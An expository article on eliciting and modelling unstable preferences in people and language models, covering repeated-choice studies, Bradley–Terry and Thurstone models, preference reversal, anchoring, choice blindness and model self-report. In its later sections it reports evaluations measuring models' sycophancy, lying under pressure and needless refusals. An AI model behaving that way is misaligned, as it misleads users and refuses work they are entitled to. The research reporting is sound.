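# Asking AI Systems What They Value, and Modelling Preferences That Do Not Stay Fixed

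## What preferences and values are, and what a changed answer can mean

Preference elicitation means getting an agent to express what it prefers. Economists and psychologists have long done this with people, through surveys and choice experiments, and AI researchers now put the same kinds of questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Agents often answer differently when asked again, but in most of this work researchers ask each question once and assume the answer would stay the same.

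In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. In one pair, patient A had no dependent children, no criminal record and no drinking habit, but was obese. Patient B had three dependent children and a normal weight, but had two convictions for serious violent crimes and drank one alcoholic drink a day. The two were otherwise equal, including in the years of life they stood to gain. Participants saw this same pair and five others six to ten times each over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some people gave the kidney to patient B in one session and to patient A a few days later.

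Answers from language models shift too. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose between pairs of outcomes while it worked on different writing tasks. For six of seven world regions, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing one death there when the task was a school essay. The same was true for two regions when the task was a video blog script, and for none when it was a news article or a Reddit post, or when there was no task.

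### The terms

A preference is an attitude that favours one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives it the form "Agent A prefers X to Y", which distinguishes it from desiring or approving of a single thing. A value is a general standard, such as honesty, that is supposed to explain many particular preferences. Someone who values the care of children might prefer patient B here and longer parental leave at work. Researchers can't observe values directly and must infer them from patterns of preferences, so claims about values are less reliable when the preferences are unstable.

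A stated preference is what an agent says it prefers when asked in the abstract, and a revealed preference is what its choices in concrete situations imply. The kidney study collected both by having participants choose between particular patients and asking those who finished all five sessions to rank the eight patient features by importance. The boundary between the two is not firm, because a verbal answer can count either as one more piece of behaviour or as a report on the agent's own mind. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states, though most economists did not go that far. Mentalists hold the opposite view, that preferences are states of mind and that a machine without such states can at most behave as if it had preferences. Functionalists identify a preference by the role it plays in producing behaviour,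 whether in a person, an animal or a machine. This dispute has to be settled to know whether a model's preferences deserve moral weight, but not to predict its choices.

Elicitation is any procedure for getting an agent to express its preferences. A common one is the forced choice, in which the agent must pick one of two options and cannot answer "equal" or "it depends". In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world to a model, asked which it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". A researcher can use many such answers to calculate utilities, which are numbers assigned so that options chosen more often get higher numbers. These utilities summarise choices and don't necessarily measure pleasure or wellbeing.

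Some of a language model's inconsistency comes from how it produces text. The model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Suppose the probability of "A" is 70% and the only other answer is "B". Two runs of the same question will then disagree 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3, counted twice), even though the model has not changed. Researchers therefore repeat each question and record how often each answer appears. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), for example, reports ten runs for each of 10,296 pairs. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, since an answer with a true probability of 70% will quite often appear five or nine times. If the model reasons in writing before it answers,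 the draws also affect the reasoning, and an early word can influence the final answer.

### Six explanations of a changed answer

The participant may have made a random error, favouring the parent but clicking on the other patient by mistake. Such errors fall evenly across days and wordings, and the share of each answer settles down with more repetitions. But simple slips seem too rare to explain the kidney results. In an earlier experiment, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed participants a confirmation window after each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. Yet people departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time on pairs that divided opinion, and about 1% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. Misclicks should be equally common on both kinds of pair. People can also make errors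 while weighing up the patients, and these would matter most when the two come out close.

A changed answer can also reflect a change in context, as when the participant picks the parent after reading a news story about orphans and the other patient after reading one about a robbery. An answer that depends on context holds steady within each context and differs between contexts by more than rewording or resampling can produce. Trhlik and colleagues made this comparison with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, using questions such as which of two countries has the more interesting culture. Changing the writing task shifted the model's choices significantly in 22 of 60 tests (37%), compared with 3 of 30 for rewording and 8 of 150 for changing the temperature. The temperature result, 5%, is about what a test at the usual threshold would flag by chance. With people, even the response format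 can flip the order of two options, which psychologists call preference reversal.

A lasting change in preference is called preference drift. For example, the participant might decide midway through the study that past crimes should not count against a patient, and choose the parent from then on. The timing is the evidence of drift, since the participant gives one answer before the decision and the other after it, without switching back. Answers given close together in time should also resemble each other more than answers given far apart. But a language model whose weights (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same cannot drift between separate conversations, so a lasting change suggests further training or a replacement model.

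The participant may also hold several competing rankings. For example, they might rank patients by family need in one frame of mind and by past conduct in another, with each ranking consistent in itself. If so, their answers should change together, so in a session where they pick the parent in this pair, they should favour parents in other pairs too. An independent error on one pair, by contrast, would not help predict the answer on the next. Statisticians can represent competing rankings with a mixture model, in which each answer comes from one of several rankings, picked at random.

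The participant may have had no settled preference to begin with. They may never have weighed children against convictions, and may be making up an answer on the spot, which psychologists call a constructed preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a ranking: those that reflection would close in exactly one way, those that could close in several ways, and those that nothing will close. Its example of the last is a person who cannot say whether they prefer the destruction of the pyramids in Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. This person's preference is indeterminate, meaning that they rank neither option above the other but are not exactly indifferent. A small improvement to one option can distinguish indeterminacy from indifference. If the participant is exactly indifferent between the patients, one extra year of life for patient A should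 settle the choice. If they still cannot choose, the preference is indeterminate. Other signs are answers that depend on the order of the lines on the screen, and frequent use of "can't say" where the format allows it. A forced choice hides this case because the agent has to answer "A" or "B" whatever its state.

Finally, the report may misdescribe the preference. The participant tells an interviewer that criminal records should not matter, then passes over the convicted patient in nearly every choice. A researcher can recognise this when behaviour stays steady but descriptions of it vary or fail to predict it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found evidence of this in language models. It compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they did, and found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did.

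More than one of these explanations can hold at once, and two answers alone are not enough to tell which do. Keswani and colleagues therefore repeated their six pairs twice within each session as well as across sessions, because a change within twenty minutes is unlikely to be slow drift. Even with over 1.2 million comparisons, Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether a new task changes a model's preference or only its inference about what the user expects.

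### Two formulas for inconsistent choices

Most statistical work on paired choices starts from random error and gives it a precise form. In the Bradley–Terry model, each option $i$ has a utility $u_i$, and the chance of choosing $i$ over $j$ depends only on the gap between their utilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) writes it with the logistic function σ, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

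$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sigma(u_i - u_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

For the kidney pair, suppose a participant adds 0.6 to a patient's utility for each dependent child, subtracts 0.4 for each conviction, and ignores drinking and weight. Patient B scores 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, and patient A scores 0. A utility gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), so the participant chooses B 73% of the time. Another participant who adds 0.8 per child and subtracts 0.2 per conviction has a gap of 2 and chooses B 88% of the time. At a gap of 0, a participant chooses each patient half the time. These probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding 10 to every utility changes nothing, and researchers have to set the zero point themselves. Trhlik and colleagues gave the outcome "no change" a utility of zero.

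The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927. Here the utility of an option varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. (This σ is a standard deviation and has nothing to do with the logistic function.) The agent chooses whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. Mazeika and colleagues use the version with a separate variance for each option:

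$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{s_{ij}}\right), \quad \text{where } s_{ij} = \sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}$$

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, used here where the Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve. With a gap of 1 between the means and a variance of 0.5 for each option, the denominator is 1 and the probability is 84%. Raising the variance of just one option to 3.5 makes the denominator 2 and lowers the probability to 69%. If an agent evaluates an option more erratically, all of that option's comparisons therefore move closer to 50%, even if its average utility stays the same. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this effect. It also assumes a regularity called strong stochastic transitivity, which an agent can violate when each option has its own variance.

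Both models assume one fixed ranking, the order of the $u_i$ or the $\mu_i$, and treat every departure from it as noise. If a participant always picks the parent in half of the sessions and always picks the other patient in the rest, a researcher who pools the answers gets 50% and therefore a gap of 0, the same result as for someone who flips a coin each time. A person who permanently changed their mind halfway through would also produce this result. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) lists conflicting utilities, and options too close to tell apart, as sources of inconsistency separate from noise.

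A single ranking also requires transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers x to y and y to z must prefer x to z. If it prefers z to x instead, its preferences form a cycle, and no set of utilities can represent them. Cycles can arise when different features decide different comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classic argument that cyclic preferences are irrational. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each preferred swap, can make three trades and end up with the original stamp and thirty cents less.

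One observed cycle proves little, though. If three options have utilities 0, 1 and 2 in the Bradley–Terry model and each pair is asked about once, the answers will form a cycle about 13% of the time, even though the underlying ranking is transitive. Coin flips would form one 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples from 500 outcomes and found that the rate fell below 1% for the largest of their 23 language models, which is good evidence against coin flipping. But they used one basic question format, and a model could have a different transitive ranking in each of several contexts.

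### Who needs to know

People who evaluate AI models need to know whether a result from one test will carry over to ordinary use. Repeating the same prompt averages out variation from sampling, but if answers vary with the task, more repetitions will only give a more precise estimate for that one context.

The question is more awkward for people who study AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration), because they may want to act on what a model says it prefers. Trhlik and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card (a developer's published report on a model) in which preferences in a narrow welfare scenario changed substantially depending on who asked and how. If the model has no settled preference, or misdescribes the one it has, granting its request may do it no good.

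Developers who train AI systems on human choices also have to interpret changed answers. A Stanford textbook on preference learning traces current training methods back to the Bradley–Terry model. One of these methods, Direct Preference Optimization, adjusts a language model using pairs of responses that people have compared. When Keswani and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on each participant's kidney choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Training methods that tolerate noise suit someone who answers erratically, while giving recent answers more weight suits someone who has changed their mind. A developer who mistakes a change of mind for noise will keep training the system towards a view the person has given up.

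## What experiments on people show about asking for preferences

Keswani and colleagues repeated one kind of question in one format. Since about 1970, psychologists and economists have also asked the same people about the same options in two different ways. The two sets of answers often conflict, even when each set is steady and people have had time to think.

### Preference reversal

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 male students choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values (the average result over many plays) are almost the same:

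$$0.99 \times 4 - 0.01 \times 1 = 3.95 \qquad\qquad 0.33 \times 16 - 0.67 \times 2 = 3.94$$

After about an hour of other work, the students saw each bet on its own. They imagined owning a ticket to play it and named the lowest price at which they would sell. A student who prefers the safe bet ought to want more money for it. Pooled over six pairs of this kind, the answers came out as follows:

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
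|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet, they put the higher price on the long shot 83% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they chose the safe bet. When they chose the long shot, they put the higher price on the safe bet only 6% of the time. The students weren't indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the safe bets they chose had an average rating of 3.10 when they later priced them lower than the long shot and 3.06 when they priced them higher.

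Random error doesn't fit the numbers. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers come from a true preference for the safe bet, and students misreport their preference at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Call the four cells of the table $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, reading across from the top left. The two error rates then cancel out, leaving

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

The table gives about 0.29 for the right-hand side. But $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, when $p$ is one half, so no value of $p$ satisfies the equation. The students split almost evenly between the two bets, so random slips should produce both kinds of mismatch about equally often.

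Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people process the bets differently in the two tasks. Someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win, because it is already in dollars, and then adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Adjusting too little hardly affects the price of a bet that nearly always pays $4, but it inflates the price of one that pays $16 a third of the time. Selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above expected value, while those for the safe bets were slightly below it. People choosing between the bets don't need a starting point, since they can compare the two feature by feature.

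A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this difference was unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). The possible losses strongly affected choices but not prices. Later eye-tracking work found that people look more at probabilities when choosing and more at amounts when pricing. In the second experiment, people named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept to sell it, which reduced the overpricing of long shots. Reversals were less frequent, though 46 of 66 people still made the predicted kind at a higher rate than the opposite kind.

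In a third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic coached 14 students one at a time and let them play the bets for money on a roulette wheel. The students set prices with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which is meant to give sellers a reason to state the lowest price they would really accept. The seller names a minimum price, a random draw produces an offer, and the bet is sold for the offered amount if that is at least the minimum. Suppose a bet is worth 400 points to you and you ask for 500. If the offer is 450, you keep the bet and miss out on 50 points of value, so exaggerating can only hurt you. Each student made every choice and set every price three times, and heard their earlier answers before the final round. Six of the 14 still reversed every time they chose a safe bet, and five more did so some of the time.

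The experimenters then tried to persuade 11 of these students to change their answers. If persuasion failed, they described a series of trades that would drain the student's points, much like the trades that cost the stamp collector thirty cents. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the trades, and two refused to change anything. One student explained that a bet's worth changed when "it wasn't being compared with something". Lichtenstein and Slovic also kept a transcript of an interview with a student who chose the safe bet all three times, even though he priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. Repeating only the choices would have shown a consistent preference for the safe bet, while repeating only the pricing would have shown a consistent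 preference for the long shot.

Practice at gambling did not remove the effect. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, both for bets that win money on average and for bets that lose it.

In 1979 the economists Grether and Plott set out to show that preference reversal had no bearing on economics. They tried to rule out ways a badly designed experiment could have produced it. People might answer carelessly when nothing is at stake, so they paid some participants according to the outcomes and others a flat fee. People forced to choose might be indifferent, so they let participants say they didn't care. The word "sell" might prompt people to haggle out of habit, so they asked some participants, without mentioning selling, what sum of money was worth as much to them as the bet. Preference reversal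 still occurred in all of these variations, as Collins and James (2015) note. It even seemed stronger when payment depended on the outcomes, although a later analysis casts doubt on the measure behind that comparison.

### Coherent arbitrariness

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that an irrelevant number could shift what people were willing to pay, even though their prices still looked sensible. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. A random device decided which of the two answers would count, and a student could end up actually buying a product.

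The table compares the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest:

| Product | Average maximum price, lowest numbers | Average maximum price, highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

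The starting number, or anchor, more than doubled every price and more than tripled four of them. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one, so someone who saw only one student's prices would have no reason to doubt them.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people arrive with a range of acceptable prices. A student might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If her number is 25, it falls within both ranges, and she may happen to say yes to the average wine. Her later answers then have to treat the rare wine as worth more than $25 too. Anyone who remembers their earlier answers and accepts transitivity will never produce a cycle, however they arrived at the first answer. Consistent answers are therefore not evidence that a value existed before the first question,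 because a person would also give them if they chose the first answer arbitrarily and tried to stay consistent with it.

The wine and keyboard results are weak evidence that people have settled preferences, because almost anyone can rank a better wine above a worse one without them. The other experiments used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price for people to remember. In one, 132 people heard a 30-second high-pitched scream. One group then said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, another group answered the same question for 50 cents, and a control group got no such question. Over nine trials, they all named the payment they needed to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40. Both groups wanted more money for longer screams, and in the same proportions. Their prices did not converge as they heard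 the noise repeatedly.

The order of the questions had a similar effect when the sounds were ten times as long. People who began with the shortest sound asked $3.78 for it and $7.15 for the ten-minute one. People who began with the ten-minute sound asked $5.16 for it and $2.01 for the shortest. Both groups asked more for longer sounds, but the amounts depended on which sound they priced first.

The anchors had no detectable effect on how participants ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or finding that a carton of milk had gone off. Participants seem to have known roughly how bad the noise was without knowing how to turn that into dollars. Anchors also affected choices that didn't involve money. When people traded the noise against drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, those first asked about one minute of noise would tolerate 82 seconds of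 it on average to avoid the drink, while those first asked about three minutes would tolerate 162.

Later attempts to repeat the price results have found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*, found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. In the largest test of the wine result, reported in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) had 316 people roll a ten-sided die twice to make a price of up to €9.90, say whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then name the lowest price they would accept. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls €5.79, a gap that chance could easily produce. The ratio between the top and bottom fifths was 1.07, whereas Ariely and colleagues had found ratios between about 2 and 3.5.

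Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that one reported failure to replicate was not a failure. They said the results Maniadis, Tufano and List obtained were entirely consistent with the original study and had been misread. There is also strong evidence for anchoring in general. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which stayed large after correction for publication bias. But it found smaller or null effects with random numbers and with incentives, and the social security experiment had both. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* reports a similar difference. Replications have found even stronger anchoring than the original studies for factual estimates, but inconsistent results for product prices.

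The large price swings for familiar goods therefore look doubtful as a general result. The claim about consistency is safer because it requires only that people's answers can be orderly even when their starting point is arbitrary, which happened several times in the noise experiments.

### Explaining one's own choices

When prices and choices disagree, asking people why they chose as they did may not explain the disagreement. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their choices and offer plausible guesses instead. In their best-known demonstration, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that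 it had affected their choice.

Critics have disputed both the inference and its scope. Newell and Shanks argued in 2014 that position may have affected choices by changing shoppers' judgements of quality. If shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the last pair, then a shopper who cited the knit was correctly reporting the judgement behind the choice, though not what had biased it. Ericsson and Simon had argued in 1980 that people can report reliably on thoughts they are having or have just had, and go wrong mainly when asked for information they never attended to. The four-to-one ratio also shows that position influenced the group but not which shoppers it influenced, so no individual's explanation is demonstrably false. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the article perhaps the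 most cited in recent consciousness research, and complained that no experimental programme had followed it up.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants who missed the switch and gave a reason were explaining a choice they had not made, so the experiment could show that an individual's explanation was false. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including detections revealed in later interviews, they noticed at most 26% of the switches. The effect is known as choice blindness.

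Most people then explained the choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had, so they cannot have been describing their original decision. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had picked, such as its smile, while looking at a solemn one. Among the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a switch.

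These people may still have preferred one face and lost track of which photograph it was in. The faces were of strangers, the choice had no consequences, and Johansson and colleagues expected that most participants would have caught the switches if they had been asked to look for them. But people missed the switch about as often when the faces looked very different as when they looked similar, and unlimited time to decide improved detection only somewhat. In a later tasting experiment, people caught no more than a third of the switches between jams or teas, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. The experiments are stronger evidence about explanations than about preferences. When someone gives a reason fluently and confidently, that doesn't show the reason played any part in their choice.

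### Constructed or discovered preferences

In a 1995 review of this research, Slovic argued that people often construct a preference while answering. The question influences the result by affecting which information people use and how they combine it. Query theory, which the psychologists Eric Johnson and Elke Weber developed with colleagues in the 2000s, describes one way this could happen. According to the theory, someone pricing a coffee mug asks themselves a series of questions, such as what is good about having the mug and what else the money could buy. They answer these one at a time, and their answers to the first make it harder to think of answers to the next. Owners tend to start with reasons to keep the mug and non-owners with reasons to take the money, so owners set higher prices. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan tested this in 2007 by having people list their reasons in the opposite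 order, and the gap between the two groups' prices largely disappeared.

Plott, who had failed to get rid of preference reversal in 1979, proposed a different view in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have consistent underlying preferences but need practice to learn how to act on them in an unfamiliar task. Their first answers are impulsive and full of errors, but with repetition, feedback and something at stake, their choices come to reflect what they want. On this view, the students pricing bets were beginners at an odd task, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how people behave in markets they know well.

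If people are discovering a value, experience should lead groups that start from different anchors to the same price, and the prices people put on bets should come to match their choices between them. Any remaining mismatches should be equally common in both directions, like ordinary errors. If people are constructing a value, repetition may make their answers more consistent within one format, because they remember and reuse them, but different formats and starting points should still produce different answers.

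The best evidence for discovery comes from auctions. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Cox and Grether had people value bets in a market with repeated rounds. The usual reversals appeared in the first round, but Collins and James report that the experiment made them less common. In other auction experiments, reversals involved smaller sums by the final round. In some experiments, the mismatches left after repetition and feedback were symmetric, as they should be if they are only noise.

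Ariely and colleagues suggest that participants in Cox and Grether's auctions might have been learning from each other rather than about themselves, since they changed their bids in response to the market price, which reflected other people's bids. To separate the two explanations, they ran an auction for the unpleasant noise in groups of six to eight people, giving everyone in a group the same starting anchor, either 10 cents or a dollar. Over nine rounds, bids converged within each group, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not converge with each other. For the 60-second noise, average bids were 67 cents in the low-anchor groups and $2.11 in the high-anchor ones. Ioannidis and colleagues also saw valuations converge within trading groups after a wine auction, and other traders' behaviour had more influence in groups of eight than in pairs. Agreement among traders is therefore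 poor evidence that any of them has discovered how much they value the item.

Practice without a market has reduced inconsistency less. The students with the roulette wheel had three rounds, reminders of their earlier answers and money at stake, and most of them still reversed their preferences. In the noise experiment, the anchor still affected prices after nine trials, even though participants had heard the noise they were pricing. Defenders of the discovery hypothesis can reply that nine trials in 25 minutes is not much experience, and that people are not used to setting a price for listening to a scream. That is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since any remaining inconsistency can be blamed on too little practice. Studies that repeat moral choices over days give people more time but usually no feedback, because no outcome would show them that they had chosen the wrong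 patient for a kidney.

Each view fits only part of the evidence. The random anchor had almost no effect on how people valued a bottle of wine, a familiar good, as one would expect if they already had a fair idea of what it was worth to them. People could rank the noise against other annoyances but had no stable price for it. How much of a preference people construct when asked seems to depend on how familiar the options are and on whether the question calls for a ranking or an exact amount. Preference purification, in which economists try to remove the errors from people's choices and recover the preference underneath, can work only where such a preference already existed.

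## Asking a model to describe its own values

A language model will readily state that it values honesty. People can give fluent reasons for choices they never made, so a model's fluency is no reason to trust its answer. How reliable the statement is depends on what produced it.

### What a self-description can rest on

A model that says "I value honesty" may be repeating its training data, which include a great deal of text about how AI assistants behave. Its developer may have trained it to describe itself as honest. It may also infer the answer from the conversation, for example if it has just corrected a user's mistake or if the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) calls it a truthful assistant. Finally, the answer may depend on the process that makes the model's choices, so that the model would answer differently if honesty counted for less in that process.

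In the first three cases, an outsider could have made the same statement after reading the same articles, the developer's training material or the transcript. The statement may still be true, since a developer who trains a model to call itself honest has probably tried to make it honest too, but it adds nothing to what the outsider could work out. The model has what philosophers call privileged access only in the last case. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face or your words.

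A model can describe itself accurately without privileged access to its own states. In 2025 Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. Later experiments in *In-Context Neurofeedback* showed that its answer followed the style of the sentence and not the actual setting, so anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess.

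### Self-knowledge as prediction

*Strangers to Themselves* tested whether models could predict their own behaviour. It covered nine models from six labs, including three that were run both with and without written reasoning. Its nine evaluations measured behaviours such as sycophancy (giving in to the user), lying under pressure and demographic bias, each under many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition was an academic subject. The experimenters measured how often the model gave up a correct answer in each subject when a user pushed back, then asked the model to predict that rate.

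The score is the correlation $r$ between the predicted and measured rates. It is 1 if they line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject also scores 0, because its answer gives no clue about where the behaviour is more likely. The table shows average scores across models and evaluations:

| Information in the question | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
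|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

With only a description to go on, the models' predictions about themselves were almost unrelated to what they did. Presenting the situation as a conflict between the model's stated values raised the score only to +0.09. Seeing the exact questions helped more, but it helped just as much when the question was about AI agents in general. (The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance.)

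The +0.35 in the last column is not quite a fair comparison, because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors. A better test compares one model's answers with its own behaviour and with that of other models. Answers given after the model had seen the exact questions correlated +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour. Privileged access should have produced a clear gap, but the difference was only 0.02.

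The experimenters also showed models their own measured rates on other conditions. This raised the score to +0.19, but a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored +0.28 using the same records. Models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's record. The useful information was in the record and available to any reader.

A weak result would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to know. To check this, the experimenters estimated how much of the measurable variation in a model's behaviour was its own:

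$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.45 and $c$ is 0.9, the share is 75%. The share was about 4% in an evaluation of which subjects models find hard, so there was almost nothing specific to each model for it to know. It reached about 97% in evaluations where models act as agents under a company's policies, but there the models saw only the opening of a long interaction and may have failed because the interaction was hard to forecast. Both problems are smaller in the sycophancy evaluation, and there too models predicted no better when asked about themselves (+0.37) than when asked about AI agents in general (+0.43).

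However, answers based on the exact questions still added a little predictive power (+0.12) after allowing for the average behaviour of other models. That could be a trace of self-knowledge, or it could come from reading the questions carefully. The three most capable models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, described themselves no more accurately than the smaller ones, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a modest advantage.

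*Strangers to Themselves* suggests that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text, and that nothing in their usual training rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not trace any answer back to its training data.

Part of the problem might be that questionnaires designed for people cover the wrong things. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 new statements about behaviours such as needless refusals and unrequested detail, and had each model respond to every statement 30 times. The models described themselves consistently, but only their descriptions of how wordy they were matched their behaviour.

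### Models trained on known preferences

More favourable results come from experiments in which researchers train a model to report on itself or give it new preferences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to predict its own responses to hypothetical situations. The model predicted them more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But the overview calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. For instance, when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their verbal judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

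A general picture of AI assistants is no help in describing preferences that someone has chosen at random. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had five random attribute weights $w_i$ between −100 and 100, and chose the option with the higher total:

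$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, rescaled so that feet and decibels are comparable. The total is like the kidney patients' utilities, which increased with each child a patient had and decreased with each conviction. The models received 50 choices for each character but not the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and estimated their weights from those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation, so many individual reports were quite inaccurate. For the original models, without the fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos cannot explain the result.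 The models also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices were not in the conversation.

Training the models on correct reports for half of the characters improved their reports for the other half, to about 0.75. They also became better at reporting the weights they used for new characters, whose preferences they had to guess (from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o). The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

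Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not have been introspecting. Fine-tuning could have taught them to choose in a certain way and, as a side effect, to describe those choices accurately. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) repeats this objection, arguing that the reports may come from stored knowledge. On this view, a model could store "Macbeth likes high ceilings" as a fact about Macbeth, just as it stores the fact that he is Scottish, without observing how it chooses for him.

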